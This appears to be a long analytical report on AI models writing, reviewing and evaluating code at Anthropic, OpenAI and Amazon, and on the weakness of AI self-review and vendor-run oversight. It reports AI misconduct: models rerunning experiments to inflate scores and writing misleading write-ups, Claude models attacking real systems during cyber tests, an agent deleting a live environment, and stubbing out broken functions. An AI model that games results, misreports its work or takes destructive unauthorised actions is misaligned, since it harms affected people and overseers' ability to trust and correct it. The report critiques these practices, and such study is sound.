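The reviewer that Anthropic began selling in March 2026 does not approve pull requests, but by July the company relied on it more heavily for its own products. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked whether a person reviews every line of production code in Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the tool, said Claude reviews every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. In sensitive areas, a human code owner must approve any change. Claude does all of the reviewing for changes to what Cat Wu, the head of product, called the outer layers. An engineer may still press the merge button, but no other person has to read the change. Wu said the team wants to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

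Over more than six months, the team moved from having people review every change to having them skip changes to files where, according to Wu, the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues. After an incident, the team works out how to make Claude catch the change that caused it, then adds that change to a collection of tests so that later versions of the reviewer do not miss it.

This is a careful way to reduce human review, but the 100% figure can include only issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading those files, the team also loses its best way of noticing that the reviewer has got worse or that the code has become harder to review. It then learns about misses mainly from incidents, after the defect has reached someone. Occasional blind checks would help. If Claude were missing a defect in 2% of these changes, an engineer who read 150 of them at random would have a 95%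 chance of finding at least one missed defect, assuming the engineer recognized any that came up.

Wu described the remaining human review in a separate interview for the technical publisher O'Reilly. For most pull requests, the reviewer skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assumes the agents have checked whether the code works. Five to ten agents examine each change in parallel, with slightly different assignments. The engineer who submits the change is responsible for it, including any bugs that appear after release, and is not supposed to rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. At least for now, engineers must understand every line an agent writes.

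Making the author responsible gives that person a good reason to be careful, but it does not provide separation of duties, because it adds no one who might see what the author missed. It also requires the code to have an author. By July, Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. A team can tell it once to watch for bug reports and propose fixes, so it may propose a fix that no one specifically requested, and the engineer who ends up responsible for that fix may know little about it.

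Cherny told a conference in June that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and that with several Claude agents taking different perspectives, "we catch pretty much every bug" (Fortune, *Claude Code is writing all the code*, 2026). Anthropic's measured result was much lower: Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Both could be true, since bugs that cause incidents have already slipped past other checks and may be unusually hard to find. But those are also the bugs that matter most, so a customer should give the measured result more weight.

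Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) explains how the Claude Code team divided the work. Fiona Fung, its director of engineering, says that people used to review everything and now review where their expertise matters, such as legal risk and security-sensitive code. She suggests that other engineering leaders track whether pull requests take less time to merge. A team can shorten that time by removing delays or by reviewing code less carefully, though Fung warns against confusing throughput with success.

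Reading every code change closely would be difficult at Anthropic's current volume. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, which overloaded its source control (the system that stores and combines code changes), so it built a replacement in five months. Unless the time engineers spend on reviews grew as much, the average change now gets less human attention.

Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* warns that old approval gates and reviews are stalling the productivity gains from tools like Claude Code. This is probably true of some gates. But Anthropic earns more if customers produce more code with Claude, and still more if they replace human reviews with its automated ones, so it is poorly placed to tell a bank which approvals are unnecessary.

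### OpenAI's agents merge their own changes

By December 2025, Codex was reviewing every internal pull request at OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that built an internal product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. Over five months, the team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and accumulated about a million lines of code.

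When Codex finishes a change, it reviews its own work and asks other agents to review it too. It responds to their comments and repeats the process until all of them are satisfied. People may review the change but do not have to, and Codex often merges it. It consults a person only when a decision requires human judgment, which leaves Codex to decide when that is.

Under IEEE 1012, these reviews have almost no independence of any kind. Lopopolo defends the approach by arguing that when agents produce far more code than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He says it would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code, and that it depends on tools built for this project. People still choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes.

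His argument is reasonable for a misplaced button on an internal tool. It is much weaker for a flaw that leaks passwords or corrupts a customer's records, because fixing the code quickly does not undo the damage. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so most of the people at risk worked for the company taking the risk.

The team later sped up. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), which summarizes a later account by Lopopolo, reports no human code reviews and 70 pull requests per engineer per week. It puts the earlier rate at 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own post has 3.5 a day, which fits the total of 1,500 much better. The increase was therefore probably about fourfold, not twentyfold. Even so, an engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading 70 pull requests would have 34 minutes for each and no time to direct the agents.

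### How often people review AI-written changes

The best outside data come from public projects on GitHub. *Who Finishes the Job?* and other recent studies draw on AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that coding agents opened there in 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them from popular projects. Its counts work out as follows:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
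|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By at least one person | 5,350 | 15.9% |

So 84% of these pull requests have no record of a person reviewing the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) gives 61.4% as the share without human review, but that appears to be the share with no recorded review of any kind.

The 84% is not the share of AI-written code that people merged unread. The researchers point out that a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting. The total also includes pull requests that nobody merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a different sample and definition and found that only 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, about 11%, had no human comments. But a comment is not always a review, and it may come from the person who assigned the task. The share of AI-written code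 that people merge unread could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

A comparison with human-written code is more informative, because people can read either kind without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of human ones, the author was the only person in the discussion. The other categories add up to 25.4% of agents' pull requests and 48.0% of human ones in which somebody besides the author took part. Human code often lacked an independent reviewer too, but AI-written code was only about half as likely to have one. Agents' pull requests also merged several times faster. Over time, more of them received some review, but independent review grew only modestly.

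AI-written code takes people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The code may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been more suspicious of it. Either way, a team that doubles its output with an agent would need more than double the review time to maintain the same standard.

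Large changes are harder for people to review. The guidance attached to PCI DSS says that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts. An automated reviewer does not tire in the same way. According to Anthropic's figures, relayed by News and Tech Updates (2026), Claude reported problems in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with under 50. These figures are a good reason to use an automated reviewer on large changes, although longer changes also contain more mistakes to find. The simplest remedy is to have agents submit smaller changes, and no more of them than people can review.

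### The market for AI reviewers

The companies that sell coding agents also sell automated reviewers for the resulting code. Anthropic's reviews generally cost $15 to $25 each. At the OpenAI team's rate of 70 pull requests per engineer per week, that would be $1,050 to $1,750 per engineer each week. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found Copilot, Codex, Google's Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q reviewing code in public projects as well as writing it. The paper uses the term "closed-loop review" for cases where AI agents are both author and reviewer, though a person may also have been involved.

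A vendor that sells both a coding agent and a code reviewer has mixed incentives. It wants the reviewer to find enough bugs to be worth buying, but a long list of serious bugs in its own agent's code is bad publicity for the agent. It can also use one product to promote the other. When GitHub released its Code Quality service on July 20, 2026, turning it on also made Copilot review every pull request to a project's main branch. Customers objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) announced on August 7 that it had reversed the change.

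CodeRabbit and Qodo sell AI code reviewers that work with other companies' coding agents, and both argue that the writer and the checker should be separate. Xu and Ye (2026) made CodeRabbit's case in *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, the day after SpaceX agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. They point out that Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, by default uses the same family of models that Cursor uses to write code. They also compare AI review to accounting, where after the Enron and WorldCom scandals US law separated auditors from the people who prepare the accounts.

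Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite one study in which models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors, and another in which code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when the models testing it came from the same family as the model that wrote it. The second finding is directly relevant, but the first may have little bearing on a fresh session, which removes much of a model's leniency toward its own work. They also cite SOC 2, a framework many corporate buyers ask suppliers to meet, and interpret it as barring whoever writes a change from approving it. But another engineer at the same company could approve the change, which would satisfy that rule without buying anything from CodeRabbit.

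Qodo's *Why AI Self-Review Fails* attributes eight times more duplicated code and a 37.6% increase in vulnerabilities to having the same AI system write and review code, citing an analysis of 211 million lines by the company GitClear. Showing this would require comparing AI-written code reviewed by the system that wrote it with AI-written code reviewed by another system, and Qodo describes no such comparison. It also cites a finding by the security company Veracode that 45% of AI-written code introduces security flaws, which is a good reason to review the code but has no bearing on who should review it.

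Qodo also argues that its reviews are independent even when they run on the same model that wrote the code, because its product supplies more context from the rest of the codebase. Extra context can expose errors, such as a change that breaks a distant program, but it may not help when the same flaw in the model affects both the writing and the review. CodeRabbit uses several models and chooses among them by task. A buyer who wants technical independence should ask either company which model will review which code.

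Almost all of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic's engineers judged whether Anthropic's findings were correct, and CodeRabbit chose which customers to quote about their discomfort with using one vendor for both jobs. One independent study, *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), analyzed 7,416 comments that automated reviewers left on 4,532 pull requests from agents. Pull requests with more of these comments took longer to resolve, and their comments were less relevant, clear and concise on average. Comment quality had no meaningful association with whether a pull request was accepted or how quickly it was resolved.

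Difficult changes may attract more comments and take longer, so this does not prove that automated reviewers waste time. It does suggest that buyers should not judge them by how many comments they make. Independent sellers have their own reason to report too much, because it is hard to justify charging for a reviewer that reports nothing for a month.

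## When the model also works on the tests and the failure reports

If a reviewer reports nothing for a month, the code may be good or the reviewer may have stopped working, and the lack of reports doesn't show which. Test software has the same weakness. If Claude writes a faulty date function, some dates come out wrong and sooner or later a user complains. But if it writes a fault into the program that scores tests, so that a test that never finished counts as a pass, everything the company checks with that program, possibly including Claude, looks better than it is.

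AI companies test new models with evaluation infrastructure, the software that sets up each task, gives the model its tools, records what it does and scores the result. This software can greatly affect the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in one automated test of AI research ability, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the program that supplies a model's instructions and tools) as with the standard one. Testing only with the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

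Engineers also look harder for some faults than for others. They are more likely to check the setup for bugs after a disappointing score on a coding benchmark than after a high one. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, because a high one may oblige the company to add expensive safeguards. So a team could fix every bug it noticed, in good faith, and still get results that make the model look more capable and safer than it is.

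Faults in safety systems can also last a long time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous material, and retroactively changed one of its ratings of chemical and biological risk to a worse one. AI-written code may have had nothing to do with the gap. But the company had relied on the earlier rating for months, and a reader could not have told from the rating itself that it was wrong.

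### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating Opus 4.6. The model also analyzed results and fixed problems through Claude Code while the team was short of time.

Anthropic itself raised the risk that a misaligned model could influence the software designed to measure it. It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It nevertheless thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own and had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

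The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence presumably came from tests that ran on the infrastructure in question. The first reason isn't circular, but it is a general belief about training that readers can't easily check. Outside testing is a better way to avoid the circularity. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 before its release, and if they used their own software, a bug in Anthropic's could not have affected their results. Other outside organizations, such as Vals AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, ran some of the tests of the model's abilities, and Anthropic ran the rest.

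Both reasons also concern sabotage, but a model can damage a test without having bad goals. It can misunderstand what the test is for, or fix a crash by skipping the case that caused it, much as Claude replaced broken functions in Bun with empty ones. Anthropic's card lists "misrepresenting tool results" among the behaviors the company investigated in Opus 4.6, and reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking. When an assistant is repairing an evaluation against a deadline, those habits seem more worrying than any secret plan.

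An AI company can check for honest mistakes fairly easily by retesting an older model, much as a laboratory tests a scale with a known weight. If the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 change after Opus 4.6 has edited the test software, the software caused the change, since Opus 4.5 is still the same. This check would miss a fault that affected only the new model, such as one in handling a feature the old model lacked, so the company would also need someone to read the edits.

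The tests may have mattered less than one would expect on the most sensitive question about the release, which was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company's safety policy required stronger measures for a model that could. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models below certain benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A separate internal team criticized the analysis, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. A bug in the test software could therefore do less harm, but the decision depended more on the judgment of people who worked for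 the seller.

### Claude as a reviewer of safety reports

In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with a restricted release, review the alignment section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That section covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A critic of the card for the next version, Opus 4.8, objected that the evaluators came largely from the same model family.

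The practice continued in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" follows the company's overall assessment of the risk from misalignment.

A model can usefully review a report of nearly 200 pages. It can check every number against its source and notice when a claim is worded more confidently in the summary than in the appendix. People tend to do this work badly late at night before a launch. The critic's objection is more about shared errors than loyalty, since experiments have found only modest self-preference when models judge code. If all Claude models regard some kind of behavior as harmless, a Claude reviewer probably won't object if the report leaves it out.

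Relying on Claude's approval also has the same problem as relying on a compiler that reproduces itself. If Anthropic's training had given its models a shared bad goal, Claude might approve the report because of it. Its approval is therefore weak evidence against that possibility, which is the one that matters most. A serious objection from Claude would still be worth investigating.

The same difficulty may affect one of Anthropic's safeguards. The August report lists reviews of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", along with sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) and other measures. But by July, Claude was the only reviewer of changes to the outer layers of Claude Code. If other teams at Anthropic work in the same way, the company relies partly on Claude to protect against Claude's own misbehavior.

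### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026 it examined the August report's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

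METR's reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but they could not rerun Anthropic's tests or search its logs for evidence it had left out. An error in the test software that made the results look better would therefore have carried over into their review.

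A member of the public could confirm less. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and readers have to trust Jurkovic and colleagues' statement that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. The METR reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

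In November METR published two more pieces, both based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

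METR gained access to more evidence, but its readers could check less of the evidence behind its conclusions. That may be a good trade, since an expert who has seen the data can judge it better than many readers who have seen only a summary. But the company under review decided which evidence the public could weigh, and it gave competition as its reason. METR did keep the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

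METR has criticized parts of the Anthropic reports it has reviewed. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the sabotage report Anthropic had promised for Opus 4.6 represented the evidence clearly on the whole, but that more analysis would have helped in some places. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

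Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can do much auditing yet. She argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. METR can mostly tell Anthropic that its argument is unconvincing, whereas a financial auditor can tell a company that it has broken an accounting rule.

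### Write-ups that leave out the failures

People who review a risk report usually read a summary of the experiments, which a model may have helped write. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported what happened when models wrote up their own research. It gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

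Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reduced this to 15% after allowing for the extra time Sol's method took and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it had.

Both models had rerun almost identical experiments and kept the best results. Doing this raises scores because training involves chance. If a useless method's results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model in training. Its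 write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they were unhelpful, borrowed or both. Owen and Bye note that this was misleading, though not directly untrue. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human paper in training. It searched the starting code for the method's name and based its own work on a partial version of it, but its write-up did not mention the method.

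It is unclear whether the models were cheating, confused or merely inconsistent, and one research task can't show how often models mislead people. But the case suggests that checking a write-up for false statements is not enough, because the important facts may appear only in the transcripts. Epoch had the transcripts, expected trouble and had no product to launch. A vendor that asks its model to analyze test results under time pressure also has the transcripts, but has less reason to look for bad news in them.

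### Looking for incidents with the model that caused them

Even a willing vendor may have too many transcripts for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

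The scan relied on "agentic search", in which an AI agent does the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company found these in August while assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic published that model's system card in February, nobody there knew that one of its evaluations had reached a real target. An outside partner had built the tests, so there is no reason to blame Claude's work on the evaluation software. METR's request seems to have helped simply because it made someone gather the files again.

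Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again was a sensible control, but a small one. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known cases may also have been easier to find, because they all came from the same partner's tests.

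Having people read a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared would not help much with events this rare. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, which would still allow for about 9,000 in the 9.2 million. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents of different kinds and counting how many the scan found would be more informative. Another company's model could then review the most borderline transcripts.

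### The Claude Code post-mortem

Many programmers complained in spring 2026 that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic largely confirmed this in a post-mortem on April 23. The underlying model had not changed, but Anthropic had made three changes to Claude Code that hurt its work.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster, then reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. On March 26 it introduced a change meant to save time by discarding Claude's old reasoning once in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code keep discarding it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to write less, which lowered the quality of its code, and removed it four days later.

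The bug in the second change, the most relevant one here, got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A company can miss bugs when testing a product through its own use because employees may be running a slightly different version from the one customers have.

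Anthropic then tested its own Code Review tool on the faulty change. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the other code repositories it needed for context, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it would also let customers' reviews use additional repositories.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that a product it sells missed a serious bug, but the experiment is less useful as evidence that the problem is solved. The engineers already knew the change contained the bug, and a reviewer that flags many harmless changes would also have flagged this one. Opus 4.7 had gone on sale a week earlier, so the result also promoted the new model. A stronger test would mix the faulty change with a hundred sound ones, run each review several times, and report the false alarms as well as the hits.

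Anthropic presented the bug as a failure of its engineering process and did not dwell on who or what had written it. Cherny's claim that Claude Code writes all of its own code suggests that Claude did. If so, Claude wrote the bug, a Claude reviewer missed it, and a newer Claude provided the evidence that it would not happen again. The persistent complaints that something was wrong came from users rather than from Anthropic's process.

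### Amazon, Kiro and the December outage

Amazon had a dispute over Kiro, the coding agent it was urging its engineers to use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an Amazon Web Services system had been down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. The newspaper also reported that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required, and that an AI tool had been involved in another outage.

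Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It blamed misconfigured access controls, which had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

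The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Wide permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to delete. Amazon is right that a careless engineer could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show an engineer would have. Most people with the authority to delete a live system hesitate before doing so, and companies often rely on that hesitation without writing it down.

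Amazon also had a reason to prefer its explanation, since it was selling Kiro and a headline about an agent deleting things would frighten customers much more than one about access settings. The newspaper's sources may have had motives as well, since many Amazon engineers disliked being pushed toward Kiro. Anthropic was an equally interested party, but its post-mortem included dates and mechanisms that customers could compare with their own experience, while Amazon's reply gave outsiders a conclusion and little they could use to test it.

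### Telling an AI fault from a user fault

Companies find it convenient to blame the setup or a person, as Anthropic did when it blamed human error for the leak of Claude Code's source. It gave a similar explanation for the break-ins. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One complaint concerns a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. The letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

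An accident can have both causes. The useful test is to change one of them and see whether the accident still happens. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, investigators rebuild the December system as a harmless copy and repeat the task 100 times under each condition.

| Who did the task | Permissions | Deletions in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Wide | 30 |
| Kiro | Narrow | 0 |
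| Another coding agent | Wide | 5 |
| Engineers | Wide | 1 |

In this case, Amazon would be right that proper permissions would have prevented the outage, but Kiro would still have been 30 times as likely as an engineer to delete the system, as Amazon's critics say. "User error" would be a fair description if the engineers had also deleted the system 30 times.

During the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The setup contributed, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards were off. But the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed one scenario and told it that the target was a real,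 unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same situation. The setup alone therefore cannot explain what happened, although the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which may account for some of their restraint.

The institute could run those replays because it had conducted the original test and kept the records. It published its findings on the same day as Anthropic's, so readers could compare two accounts from parties with different interests. For most failures, an investigator would need the following:

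| Evidence | What it can settle | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the full transcript | Whether the user asked for the harmful step | The user and often the vendor |
| A log of commands and approvals | Whether a person authorized it | Whoever runs the system |
| Access settings from before the failure | Whether the agent had more power than it needed | Whoever runs the system |
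| Model version and hidden instructions | Whether a recent change to the product contributed | The vendor |
| Similar failures elsewhere | Whether this was a freak event or a pattern | The vendor |
| A copy of the system for replays | Whether a person or another agent would have done the same | Whoever runs the system |

When a customer's system fails, the customer and the vendor each hold part of the evidence. A customer that saved its logs can disprove a false claim that it authorized a deletion, but it cannot find out whether the same agent deleted three other customers' databases that week. In the Kiro case, Amazon sold the agent, employed the user and ran the system, so it held all the evidence in the table. It could settle most of the argument by publishing the session transcript and the access settings, with sensitive details removed.

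## How vendors count and advertise the code their models write

AI vendors often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Outsiders usually cannot recalculate this figure because the code and the records of who wrote it are private. A high share advertises the product, so it helps to know exactly what each vendor counted.

### The figures so far

In May 2025 Cherny estimated that Claude Code had written about 80% of its own code. In January 2026 he said that the tool had written 100% of his code for more than two months, without even small edits by hand, and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. An Anthropic spokesperson gave lower figures that month, 70% to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Cherny may have been using a looser definition, or rounding up from what he saw around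 him. In June he told a conference that Claude Code was 100% written by Claude Code.

Anthropic published a more carefully defined figure the same month in *When AI builds itself*, where it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that the article appeared as Anthropic was preparing to go public.

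Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the same month that Google's figure was well over 30%, but he was counting code in which engineers had accepted AI suggestions. Both statements are too old to compare with Anthropic's figures for 2026. OpenAI's 100% figures cover only one researcher, who posts as Roon, and the single internal product that Lopopolo described.

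| Date | Company | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | The company's code |
| April 2025 | Google | Well over 30% | New code that includes accepted AI suggestions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | About 80% | Claude Code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 100% | Cherny's own code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | The company's code |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | 100% | One researcher's code |
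| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into production |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 100% | Claude Code |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 26% | AI research and development that Claude led |

The last figure is much lower because it measures how much work Claude leads, rather than how much code it writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. If an engineer spends a day working out a design with Claude and then has it write every line, the code is 100% AI-written, but Claude did not lead the work.

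The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned a level on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more of people's working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy.

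That rise probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A type of task adds nothing to the total until Claude reaches the "leads" level, and then it counts in full, so a small improvement across many tasks can raise the total a lot. More than 90% of the work was already at least at the next level down, where people and AI collaborate. Claude also graded how much Claude had done, which is a familiar problem. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor these measurements, which would help if they can regrade a sample of tasks themselves.

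### What counts as code written by AI

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month. Claude writes 50 of them, which add 18,000 lines, and people write the other 50, which add 2,000. Claude has written 90% of the lines and 50% of the changes. Neither figure shows whether the people's short changes were trivial edits or difficult repairs.

The numbers also depend on what the team decides to include. Suppose 8,000 of Claude's lines are in files generated by a tool Claude ran, such as a list of the exact version of every outside package, and 4,000 more are tests. Claude also wrote 20,000 lines of throwaway scripts that nobody merged. People edited 10 of Claude's pull requests before merging them, and used Claude's help on 30 of their own.

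| What the team counts | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| All lines written, including throwaway scripts | 38,000 of 40,000, or 95% |
| Merged lines | 18,000 of 20,000, or 90% |
| Merged lines without generated files | 10,000 of 12,000, or 83% |
| Merged lines without generated files or tests | 6,000 of 8,000, or 75% |
| Pull requests with any help from Claude | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Pull requests that Claude wrote | 50 of 100, or 50% |
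| Pull requests that Claude wrote and nobody edited | 40 of 100, or 40% |

A vendor could honestly report anything from 40% to 95% for this month. Counting commits would give another figure, because an agent that saves its work every few minutes makes more commits than a person who saves once a day. All of these measures undercount the work of an engineer who improves a program by deleting 500 lines.

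Anthropic's figure of over 80% is the share of lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. This excludes scripts and experimental code, which its leaders include when they say 90% or more. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines came from other tools, not from people. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 lines, other tools wrote 10 and people wrote 8, Claude's share would be 91% with the other tools' lines excluded. But the measure may also overstate Claude's contribution, since wordy code raises its share. Anthropic does not explain how it classifies a line that Claude wrote and a person then changed.

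The Decoder covered the same article under a headline saying that Claude now wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code. That figure is a looser estimate by Anthropic's leaders, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote to explain why its measured figure is lower.

### Redwood Research's check of the 90% claim

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles reported the "absolutely true" statement.

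Soon afterwards, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which compares Amodei's public statements with one another and with what Anthropic employees said in private conversations. Redwood proposes counting the kind of code that employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. This excludes code that models produce during training and probably excludes one-off scripts. The prediction seemed to be about programming in general, but Redwood charitably judged it as a prediction about Anthropic alone.

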